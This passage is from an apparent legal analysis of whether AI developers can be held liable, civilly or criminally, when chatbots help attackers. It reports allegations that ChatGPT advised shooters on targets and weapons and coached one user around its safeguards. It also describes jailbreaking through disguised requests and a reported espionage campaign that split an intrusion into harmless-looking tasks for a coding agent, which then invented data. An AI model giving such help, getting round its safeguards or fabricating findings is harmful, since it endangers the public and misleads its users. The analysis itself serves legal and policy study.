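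The same amount of text from a model may be slight help with one act and most of the work in another, depending on what the act requires. A man who wants to shoot people at a station needs a gun, a way in and the will to do it, and information is a fairly small part of that. Breaking into a company's computers consists mostly of analysis and code, which a model can produce.

The number of messages can overstate how much a model helped. According to Joshi's suit over the Florida State shooting, Ikner and ChatGPT exchanged more than 16,000 messages (Carroll, 2026, *ChatGPT Helped Mass Shooter Plan Rampage in Florida, Says Lawsuit*). But many of their chats were about homework, exercise and dating. A court should count only the answers that served the attack, and one answer that solved a problem Ikner could not solve alone may outweigh hundreds he never used.

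Presence is harder to apply, because a developer's employees are never at the scene. In *Rael v. Cadena* (1979), one of the cases behind the Halberstam test, a New Mexico court held a bystander liable for a beating because he had shouted "Kill him!", although he never touched the victim. His presence mattered because he could urge the attacker on during the beating. A chatbot on an attacker's phone can do much the same, and can also adjust its advice to what he reports.

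Investigators say Ikner was on campus for an hour before the shooting, according to KSL's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*, and Joshi alleges that he was still asking ChatGPT questions that day. If the station attacker types from the entrance that the police have moved, and the chatbot revises his route, that help is as immediate as advice over the phone. But the timing matters only if he uses the answer, and one of Ikner's last questions allegedly concerned a shotgun that then failed to fire. A person at the scene can also see what is happening and walk away, a chance no employee had. Live answers are therefore good evidence of direct help, but not good evidence that the developer knowingly stood by.

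Bakari Sellers, a lawyer for Chabba's family, says ChatGPT "befriended" Ikner and encouraged his delusions, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting*. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user and remembers what he said last week may well influence him as a friend would. But to the company, he is one account among hundreds of millions. In *Taamneh*, Justice Thomas described the platforms' relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", and most developers could describe their relationship with an attacker the same way.

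The defendant's state of mind overlaps with the knowledge element. Henderson and colleagues think the required mental state is nearly impossible to prove at the scale of modern AI systems. They describe one possible exception, in which a company tells the employees who rate its model's answers to make the model always helpful, and does not exempt requests for help with crime. They call this an egregious lapse that plaintiffs could probably prove. But the lapse would show only that the company made a kind of misuse easier, so it would be better evidence of negligence than of conscious help with a particular shooting.

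Duration, like the number of messages, can mislead. Joshi describes months of chats, but months of ordinary service don't count as help with an attack. The relevant period starts when the answers begin to serve the attacker's plan. The days after someone at the company learns of the plan matter most, even if there are only two.

### Whether it matters that the information was public

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said ChatGPT had answered Ikner with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on where and when to find the most potential victims and which gun and ammunition to use. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder.

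The public-information defence combines an argument about causation with an argument about substantiality. The causation argument is that the attacker would have found the information anyway, but whether that is true depends on the attacker. Ikner was a student at the university and could see for himself when the student union was full, so ChatGPT's alleged answer may have changed nothing, but a stranger to the campus might have relied on it.

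This argument is most useful to OpenAI against the negligence claims, because plaintiffs normally have to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Aiding and abetting is less demanding on this point. A defendant can be liable even if the wrongdoer could have done without the help or found it elsewhere. Hamilton was liable even though Welch could have kept his own books.

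The substantiality argument is that help anyone can get for nothing is not worth much. That is convincing for a single fact, such as a station's busiest hour. It is much less convincing when a chatbot has done something with the facts:

- It can select them. Someone with a search engine has to work out which facts matter and find them among thousands that don't. According to The Decoder, Joshi's complaint quotes an answer about how many victims a school shooting needs to attract national attention. ChatGPT allegedly gave a rough threshold and then explained which circumstances would change it.
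- It can tailor them. A manual describes a type of gun, whereas ChatGPT allegedly worked from photographs of the guns Ikner had.
- It can correct the user's mistakes. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT suggested improvements to a device Van Rootselaar had made. A novice working alone often cannot tell what has gone wrong.
- It can encourage him. Encouragement is not information, so it makes no difference what is on the internet. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner, and the chats should show who is right.

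The defence therefore defeats a claim that supplying isolated facts was substantial help, and in a negligence case it may also defeat causation if the attacker could easily have found those facts. It defeats neither claim when the model wrote a plan for the attacker's particular circumstances, unless he could have produced much the same plan himself. A court can compare what he had after the chat with what an ordinary search would have given him.

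### What refusals prove

A model that refuses some requests is still responsible for the help it gives by answering others, just as a pharmacist who turns a poisoner away eighteen times and serves him on the nineteenth visit has still supplied the poison. OpenAI's count of more than 1,800 refusals, its strongest number in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, therefore does not offset any help the model gave in its other responses.

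The number of dangerous requests from Van Rootselaar that ChatGPT answered depends on its refusal rate. If it refused 99% of them, 1,800 refusals would imply about 18 answers. If it refused 90%, there would be about 200. A court would still have to read the answers to see how useful they were.

Some refusals may have been partial. According to Bot Mutiny, the cautious answers that Van Rootselaar complained about were "safe-completion" responses, OpenAI's term for answers that try to be useful while leaving out the dangerous part. If OpenAI counted these as refusals, the plaintiffs can fairly ask how much she learned from them.

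Refusals are better evidence of the developer's state of mind. A company that trains its model to refuse, and whose model usually does, is unlikely to have wanted the attack.

Users can sometimes get around a model's refusals by disguising their requests, which developers call jailbreaking. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that jailbreaking would significantly affect a developer's liability, and that internal tests might show which crimes the developer already knew about. A successful disguise makes it harder to prove that the developer knew of the attack, but the model's help is just as substantial. If the developer's own testers had found that the same disguise worked, the model's refusal of thousands of undisguised requests would be a weak defense against a negligence claim.

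### How much models add to an attacker's ability

Researchers measure a model's contribution by comparing people who can use it with people who have only the internet. They call the difference uplift. Much of this work concerns biology, because developers and governments fear that models could give novices skills that used to take years of training.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

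Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

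*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without models on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

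That study was smaller, with 57 participants, some of whom had experience testing models or writing prompts. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience usually did one task each. The participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

The two results are compatible, because a model can supply knowledge more easily than practical skill. In the laboratory trial, the models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. Developers' own tests also suggest some uplift. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision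 to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier studies of this kind often had only eight to ten participants.

Both 2026 papers tested models from 2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Their results also provide little evidence about shootings. A shooting takes far less expertise than making a virus, so a gunman may gain less from a model.

### Why an average does not prove help to one person

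Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed at a task without a model, and 14 of another 100 succeed with one. This 1.4-fold increase matches the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial. If the model never hindered anyone, about 4 of the 14, or 29%, owe their success to it. It is therefore more likely than not that any one of the 14 would have succeeded without it.

Courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), parents blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Ninth Circuit held that statistics could show that the drug had probably caused a child's injury only if the drug more than doubled the risk. Victims of an attack who relied on a 1.4-fold average would fail that test. The 4.16-fold result would not necessarily satisfy it, because it measures correct answers to test questions, not completed attacks.

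A group's average success rate can also stay the same even if a model has large effects on individuals, because it might help one novice correct a mistake and mislead another. The attacker's own chats are therefore much better evidence of how much the model helped him, since they may show that he was stuck, what the model told him and whether he followed its advice. Uplift studies are more useful for showing what a developer could have foreseen, which matters for negligence.

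### The station attacker, before and after a warning

If the station attacker asks only for general facts and never reveals his aim, the developer should win on both elements. Thousands of other people need the same answers, and a reader could not tell from them what he was planning. The result might change if, for example, an employee had learned of the attack from another source and, wanting it to succeed, let the chatbot keep answering him.

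Now suppose the user states his aim, and over three evenings the chatbot writes and revises a plan that he follows. No employee sees the chats. The help is substantial, as it would be if a retired guard had written the plan, and the public-information defence fails because no website contained the plan. But the developer should still defeat the aiding-and-abetting claim for lack of knowledge, unless a court imputes the model's "knowledge" to the company. A record showing that a reviewer had read and understood the chats before the chatbot gave its last useful answer would be decisive. Without such a record, negligence is the better claim.

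In a third version, a reviewer reads the plan on Monday and urges managers to close the account and call the police. They do neither, and on Wednesday the chatbot revises his route. The developer now knows about a particular attack and continues to provide help designed for it. Unless the court requires proof that the developer's purpose was to bring about the attack, this claim should survive a motion to dismiss, and a jury could well find the developer liable. The developer would have a strong defence if it had closed the account on Monday and he had received no further help.

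Henderson and colleagues predicted in 2023 that the law would exclude liability "in all but the most extreme AI cases". They thought it extraordinarily unlikely that someone at a company would actively allow a model to give such advice. That prediction holds for the first two versions of the station case, but the allegations over Tumbler Ridge make the third seem more plausible. British Columbia's suit also accuses OpenAI's leaders of overruling their staff, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

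OpenAI did, however, close the account its staff had reviewed, and it says it did not learn of Van Rootselaar's second account until after the shooting, OPB reports. If that is true, the company did not knowingly keep answering her.

### An agent that carries out part of an intrusion

An AI agent is a model that can use other software and choose its next step based on the results. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, while the human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

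The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

If a victim sued the developer on facts like these, substantiality would be the easiest element to prove. The agent performed much of the intrusion rather than just explaining how to carry it out, and it was running while the intrusion took place, which is about as close to presence as software can come. The group relied mostly on freely available tools, but that would not help the developer much, because the agent contributed by operating and coordinating them.

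An agent can do most of the work without providing much uplift, though, and this well-resourced group might have managed without it, given more people and more time. The agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results. A court could therefore attribute less of the damage to the agent, but doing most of the labour would still be substantial help.

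The victim would probably fail to prove that Anthropic knew about the wrongdoing. The operators lied about their purpose, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any employee knew the truth before the company detected them.

The result could be different if staff had identified an account as part of the attack and left it running because the customer paid well. The case is harder if a company leaves such an account open for a day to find out which organisations are in danger. The company knowingly lets its model keep helping the attackers, but it does so to stop the attack. A court that requires culpable participation should not hold the company liable, at least if the delay was short and the company warned the victims it found.

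### Models sold for crime and models altered by strangers

Suppose a company removes a model's safeguards, advertises it to people who want to defraud pensioners, and sells a subscription to a man who uses the model's messages to empty a widow's bank account. This is the strongest of these cases for the plaintiff, even though the company knows neither person's name, because it chose to help with this kind of fraud and designed its service for it. Like Direct Sales, the company dealt directly with the wrongdoer and profited from what made his business illegal.

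Henderson and colleagues also think liability is more plausible for those who fine-tune a model for an explicitly harmful purpose, if the plaintiff can prove the required state of mind. Here the advertisements would be evidence of that state of mind, like Paladin's catalogue. The widow would still have to show that the service helped with the fraud against her. If the man had subscribed but written every message himself, she would probably lose, regardless of the advertising.

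Developers of open-weight models give up much more control. They publish the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. A stranger can then train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Suppose he posts the altered copy online, and the station attacker downloads it and uses it to write his plan.

The plan may be just as useful to the attacker as one from a commercial chatbot, but the original developer's link to it is much weaker. The developer has no account to close and cannot read his chats, and both the stranger and the attacker made their own choices after the release. The developer is in a better position than the gun makers in the Mexico case, who were still supplying the dealers. It should defeat an aiding-and-abetting claim even if it knew that people often remove such safeguards. To win,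 the victims would need something like messages in which the stranger told the developer's staff about the planned attack and they helped him alter the model for it.

The stranger is more exposed to liability than the developer because he removed the safeguards himself, but he too is liable only if he knew enough about the wrong he was helping with. Publishing an altered model for anyone to use does not prove he knew about a shooting. Another company that runs the altered copy as a public chatbot can see the attacker's chats and cut him off. Once one of its reviewers has read his plan, the company is in the same position as the commercial developer whose managers ignored the warning.

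## Criminal complicity and material support for terrorism

A prosecutor who charges a developer with taking part in an attack must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, while victims who sue over the attack need only show that their account is more likely than not to be true.

The Supreme Court based the civil test in *Taamneh* partly on criminal cases, so the civil and criminal tests have much in common. But criminal law doesn't require the help to be substantial, and someone who assists with one small part of a crime can be guilty of all of it. Intent is usually harder for prosecutors to prove than assistance. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that criminal aiding and abetting typically requires an act done "with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed". Extensive help may be evidence of that purpose, but the purpose itself must still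 be proved.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, after his prosecutors had read the chats between ChatGPT and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that is committed or attempted is a principal, as guilty as the person who carried it out. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that he specified a charge of being a principal in first-degree murder. Newsday reported that he acknowledged ChatGPT is not a person and said his office was entering "uncharted territory".

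The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm others or themselves, reporting crimes, and cooperating with the police. It also demanded a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT and organisation charts for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, lists the requests, which do not mention internal messages about Ikner or the results of safety tests. Prosecutors seem to have started by finding out what OpenAI's rules were and whom they might question.

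OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" and had given factual answers available from public sources. She said the company contacted the police after the shooting to share information about the account, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

Uthmeier later added the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students to the investigation. The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. In September, Uthmeier's office still described the criminal investigation as ongoing, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). By the end of that month, the office had announced no charges against OpenAI.

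### What the comparison with a person assumes

Even a human who gave Ikner the same answers would not automatically be guilty. If a student at an information desk had told him when the union was busiest, thinking he wanted to hand out leaflets, she would have committed no crime. His questions about school shootings make a helper's innocence harder to believe, especially since he asked some of them in the hours and minutes before the attack, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). A person who heard all this in one conversation might well have understood what he was planning.

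In *Staten v. State* (1988), a case about a getaway driver, Florida's supreme court held that a principal must intend the crime to be committed and do something to assist it, so understanding the plan is not quite enough. A jury could infer that intent if a person understood the plan and kept giving useful advice, since that person would have had little innocent reason to continue. Uthmeier relies on this inference in his comparison, but then attributes the intent to a company in which perhaps nobody had it.

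Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, accepts that a person who gave ChatGPT's answers would be an accomplice. But she argues that software has no stake in what its user does and no desire for him to succeed, so prosecutors must look for a guilty human at the company. She expects developers to rely on cases like *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service in California, knew that some of his customers were prostitutes but gave them the same service as everyone else. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the charges against him.

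That defence fits OpenAI's case if nobody there knew about Ikner. It is less reliable for a developer whose staff have read an attacker's plan, because the *Lauria* court limited its reasoning to minor offences. The court thought that if the operator of an answering service knew a customer was using it to collect a ransom, that knowledge alone might be enough to charge him. Florida courts need not follow a California decision, but a prosecutor could cite *Lauria* to argue that continuing to serve a known killer is evidence of intent.

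### How a company commits a crime

Courts usually decide whether a company had criminal intent by looking at the intent of someone who acted for it. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railway's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers, and the Supreme Court held that the railway was guilty as well. Under the federal rule that grew out of that case, a company is criminally liable for an employee's crime if the employee was doing his job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. But for serious crimes, some states require that a senior manager committed, approved or recklessly tolerated the offence.

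Florida would therefore need to find an employee who intended the murders, and it is hard to see who that could be. The victims' own complaints allege that ChatGPT never passed Ikner's conversations to a human reviewer. OpenAI's engineers surely knew that some users would ask about violence, but they did not intend this man to kill anyone. Rushing a model out to beat a competitor would not show an executive's intent to kill either. The executive would have meant to benefit the company, which is one of the conditions in *New York Central*, but that condition only determines whether the company is liable for an employee's crime.

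The model could hardly take the employee's place in supplying a guilty mind. Just Security expects companies to become criminally liable for their AI agents more often, and cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. But Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness, not intent, so the case shows only that a company can be responsible for what its chatbot tells people.

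### Recklessness as an alternative charge

Uthmeier has described his inquiry more broadly than his theory of murder. He wants to know "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and whether people at OpenAI saw the danger and carried on for profit. Those questions are about recklessness or negligence. Legal experts told the news agency AFP that charges based on recklessness or negligence were the most plausible, and one of them, the law professor Matthew Tokson, thought prosecutors would in practice need internal documents showing that OpenAI had recognised the risks (The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026)). These charges are often misdemeanours, but in Florida a person who causes a death through "culpable negligence", which is close to recklessness, commits manslaughter, a felony.

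In *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) think the subpoenas point towards a case of this kind. They think the state hopes to show that OpenAI knew of the risk, made its design choices anyway and told the public something different. They also treat consciously ignoring clear risks as a possible basis for a developer's criminal liability in general. That may be right for manslaughter, but it would not satisfy the rule in *Staten*, because someone who ignores a risk of murder does not necessarily intend murder.

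Prosecutors have rarely won such cases against manufacturers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. The state argued that executives had known about the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. When an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service.

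Prosecutors did better in a California case, where the warnings were much more specific. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been involved in about 30 incidents with people and other dogs. Neighbours and professionals told her to muzzle and train them, but she didn't, and the dogs killed a neighbour. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a person can be guilty of murder without intending to kill if she knows that her conduct endangers someone's life. Just Security infers that a developer would have to ignore repeated and credible warnings of specific, imminent harm to meet that standard. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI received such a warning about Ikner, but the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that the company's own safety team gave one in their case.

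### Federal aiding and abetting

Federal law has its own version of the Florida rule. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence is punishable as a principal. The section creates no separate crime. It would not ordinarily apply to a campus shooting, because most murders violate only state law. It could apply to a computer intrusion, and to the station attack, because 18 U.S.C. § 1992 makes it a federal crime to attack people at many railway stations.

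Two cases show what federal prosecutors look for when a business serves criminals. According to the indictment in the first, staff at the advertising site Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to hide what was for sale and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderation. The government charged seven people in 2018 under a statute that requires intent similar to that for aiding and abetting. Two pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more on at least some charges. FedEx, by contrast, gave illegal online pharmacies the same service as its other customers, though it shipped their drugs even after repeated official warnings. The Justice Department dropped its case against FedEx four days into the trial without explaining why, so the case set no precedent.

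Most developers look more like FedEx than Backpage. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker on getting around its own safeguards, which superficially resembles the coaching at Backpage. But Backpage's employees did the coaching themselves and knew why customers wanted it. A prosecutor would need similar evidence about OpenAI's employees, such as evidence that they left the weakness in place because it attracted criminals. The Justice Department's stated policy also favours developers. In August 2025, the head of its criminal division, Matthew Galeotti, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets, however, and such a policy does not bind later officials.

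### Material support for terrorism

Two terrorism statutes could be more dangerous for a developer, because neither requires proof that it wanted an attack to succeed. Both prohibit providing "material support or resources", which Congress defined as almost any property or service, including weapons, money, training and "expert advice or assistance". Training must teach a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and expert advice must draw on "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". A chatbot's help with building a bomb easily fits this definition. Telling someone a station's busiest hour is not expert advice, but looking it up for them could still be a service.

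18 U.S.C. § 2339A makes it a crime to provide such support "knowing or intending" that someone will use it to prepare or carry out any of the violent offences it lists. The recipient does not have to belong to a terrorist group. The list includes § 1992, so the statute could cover the lone gunman at the station. In one version of that case, a reviewer reads his plan on Monday, managers leave his account open, and the chatbot revises his route on Wednesday. The managers did not want anyone to die, which would help them against a charge of aiding and abetting, but § 2339A would require only that they knew he would use the chatbot for the attack.

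They could still argue that they merely failed to cut off a customer, but a company that keeps answering a user's questions is plainly still providing a service. A better defence would be that they doubted the user was serious. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they knew, and an employee who thinks an attack is possible does not know that it will happen.

The other statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2339B, applies to support for a foreign organisation that the US government has designated as terrorist. The provider must know that the group is designated or that it engages in terrorism. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a designated group, to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. The human rights group argued that it could not be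 guilty unless it intended to further terrorism.

The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress had required knowledge about the group but not intent to further its attacks. He reasoned that peaceful help could free the group's resources for violence and make it look legitimate. He held that the First Amendment did not protect the training because the statute left Americans free to speak and write independently, even in the PKK's favour, and restricted only support given to such a group or in coordination with it. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have required proof that people engaged in this kind of political speech knew or intended that it would assist terrorist acts.

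A chatbot that serves a member of such a group does not necessarily support the group. In *United States v. Farhane* (2011), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of Rafiq Sabir, a doctor who had sworn loyalty to al-Qaeda and offered to treat its wounded fighters, but distinguished him from a hospital doctor whose patients happen to include al-Qaeda members. By the same reasoning, a developer whose chatbot helps an Islamic State (ISIS) member with his daughter's homework is helping him as a father rather than supporting ISIS. If he has the chatbot write the group's recruitment messages or manage its payroll, the help goes to ISIS even though the request came from one member.

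The developer would also have to know whom it was serving, not just that some of its users probably belong to ISIS. If a reviewer identified an account as belonging to ISIS's media office, and managers knowingly let the chatbot keep serving it, the company could face criminal liability. It helped the platforms in *Taamneh* that they offered their services to everyone on the same terms, but Section 2339B has no exception for such services. Prosecutors also would not have to connect the help to an attack, unlike victims suing under JASTA.

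A commercial motive is not a defence. In 2022, the French cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty to conspiring to support ISIS and another group, and agreed to pay about $778 million. It had paid both groups so that its factory in Syria could keep operating. However, Lafarge's executives had negotiated with the groups' intermediaries, which is much stronger evidence of knowledge than an unanswered alert in an AI developer's safety queue.

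### Section 230 in a criminal case

Section 230 exempts federal criminal law, so it would not protect a developer against any of these federal charges, and a federal prosecutor does not have to show who wrote the chatbot's answers. Most state charges are not exempt, and § 230(e)(3) blocks those that are inconsistent with the section.

In 2016, California charged Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and two founders with pimping offences. A state judge dismissed the case under Section 230 because other people had written the advertisements. When the state tried again, a second judge dismissed the pimping charges but allowed money laundering charges. Section 230 did not block the federal indictment in 2018 because it does not limit the enforcement of federal criminal law.

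If Florida charged OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers, the company could therefore raise Section 230, but it would have to argue that someone else had provided the answers. Uthmeier's description of AI as something that "picks the hour, chooses the place, and walks someone through the plan" would help the state, because it presents the model as the source of the plan. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers from public sources, which fits a Section 230 defence better but does not establish one.

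Florida might avoid the problem by basing a charge on OpenAI's failure to alert the police, which has less to do with publishing. But as in a civil suit, the state would first have to identify a law that required OpenAI to report Ikner.

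## Monitoring, incentives and proposed laws

Suppose the station attacker describes his plan to chatbots from two companies. The first company employs people to read conversations that its software flags, and a reviewer reads his on Monday. The second has no reviewers. If both chatbots keep helping him until he attacks on Friday, his victims have a serious aiding-and-abetting claim against the first company but almost none against the second, because nobody there knew about him.

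The suits against OpenAI follow the same pattern. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who say that OpenAI staff reviewed the attacker's account, accuse the company of aiding and abetting, but Joshi makes no such claim.

Henderson and colleagues see a similar problem in Section 230. A system that repeats word for word a stranger's post encouraging suicide may be protected, but a developer that fine-tunes its model to avoid such material may lose protection, and no fine-tuning is perfect. They write that companies that "put their head in the sand may be immune", while those that try to improve their models may not be. They add that records of this work could show that a company knew its model could cause a particular kind of harm. Where the law requires recklessness or knowledge, a developer might therefore avoid liability by not examining what its model generates or why.

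The Section 230 half of this argument is weaker. Under the material contribution test, a developer that trains its model to refuse requests for bomb recipes has not helped to write a recipe that the model produces despite that training. That reasoning would not cover sample answers that the developer writes for the model to imitate. If other courts adopt Judge Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*, Section 230 would not protect text that a model composes anyway, so the risk of losing protection would mainly affect systems that quote or closely summarise other people's pages.

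The part of the argument about knowledge is harder to answer. In principle, the law penalises a company for continuing to serve a user after reading his plan, and the company in the example could have closed the account on Monday. But reviewers seldom find a plan that clear. More often they find a disturbing story that may be fiction, leave the account open, and create a record that a jury may read after an attack. A company that expects many such cases has a reason to review less.

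### The comparison with 1996

Congress faced a similar problem when it wrote Section 230, because Prodigy had made itself liable for libel by moderating its boards. Henderson and colleagues think the same problem may have returned, and that courts could use § 230(c)(2), the moderation provision, to correct it. On their reading, trying in good faith to remove false statements should not make a developer liable if it would not otherwise be. It helps here that the provision applies even if the service itself created the material it removes. But they doubt that it would cover messages a company writes by hand for its model to deliver.

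Their reading does little to keep a developer's knowledge from being used against it. Section 230(c)(2) protects a company from liability for restricting access to material, but the station victims are suing over answers the chatbot gave and would use the reviewer's notes only as evidence. *Zeran* solved this problem for services that host users' posts, but it relied on § 230(c)(1). A developer whose model wrote the answers may not have that protection at all, so it may be in roughly the position Prodigy was in before Congress acted.

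### Pressures to look

Negligence law creates the opposite incentive. A jury can ask whether a careful company would have reviewed flagged chats, and saying that it never looked would then count against the company. Henderson and colleagues accept that spending on safety may count as reasonable care. But this incentive depends on courts finding that developers owe a duty to strangers, which no court has yet decided in the shooting cases. It can also lead to the wrong precautions. Henderson and colleagues expect some companies to add more warnings about trusting the model instead of making it safer.

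The wilful blindness doctrine covers only the crudest evasion, such as telling staff not to open an alert that is probably accurate. It does not apply to a company that never built an alert system, so it could make having a half-built system riskier than having none.

Reputation and regulation also give companies reasons to monitor their users, and companies do so despite the legal risk. OpenAI had reviewers before either shooting suit existed, and Anthropic found and disclosed the espionage campaign that used its coding agent. But concern for reputation may also lead a company to conceal what it finds. Some Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's executives kept quiet about the attacker to protect the company's image.

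### What monitoring and refusals cost users

A developer that fears liability can also make its model refuse more. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a model that says only flattering things about people, or nothing at all, because its developer cannot predict which statements will be false. Such a model would be a poor history tutor and might withhold true information about a sexual predator. Refusing questions about violence most hurts people with an innocent reason to ask, such as novelists, security staff and frightened students. An attacker can often rephrase the question or use a model with fewer safeguards.

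Surveillance also harms people who have done nothing wrong. The software described earlier flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people among 100 million users. A company that closed every flagged account would cut off about 111 harmless people for each attacker. Careful review would reduce those mistakes cheaply, since ten minutes an account adds up to about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. But a stranger would then read 10,000 harmless people's conversations, which might concern their health, marriages or suicidal thoughts, and the police might visit some of them. Others would stop confiding in a chatbot, including some who might have been talked out of violence. These harms are a good reason not to require companies to read everything, though they do not justify ignoring an explicit plan to shoot people on Friday.

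### Bills that would change the law

Legislators have proposed several ways to settle these questions. The table lists measures that address immunity separately from those that address what a plaintiff must prove.

| Measure | Question it answers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (2023) | Immunity | Expired in January 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Elements of the wrong | Introduced in the Senate |
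| Trump America AI Act (2026) | Both | Discussion draft |
| White House framework (2026) | Immunity from state law | Recommendation to Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Neither | In House committees |
| Senate talks on catastrophic risk (2026) | Possibly the elements, through a duty of care | No text published by mid-September |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Elements, through design duties | Enacted |
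| Colorado's new AI law (2026) | Neither | Enacted |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Henderson and colleagues say would clarify that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. The bill would have removed a defence without creating a new claim, so the station victims would still have had to prove negligence or knowing help. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

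Hawley then joined Senator Dick Durbin on the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that defines what developers could be sued for. It would treat AI systems as products and make a developer liable for harm caused by its failure to use reasonable care in designing one. The developer would also be strictly liable for a system that is "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A plaintiff who sues over a missing warning would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it. None of these claims requires the developer to know of a particular attacker, so a company would gain no protection from them by not monitoring its users.

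The station victims would do much better under this bill than under *Taamneh*, but they would still have to show that the chatbot caused their injuries. The bill also makes anyone who intentionally misuses a system liable. If the developer and the user both contributed to the harm, each is liable for the share they caused, so a developer could argue that the attacker caused nearly all of it. The bill has no provision on Section 230 either, so developers could still raise that defence. Its findings state that it sets product rules "without implicating expressive speech", but that statement would not bind a court deciding a First Amendment challenge.

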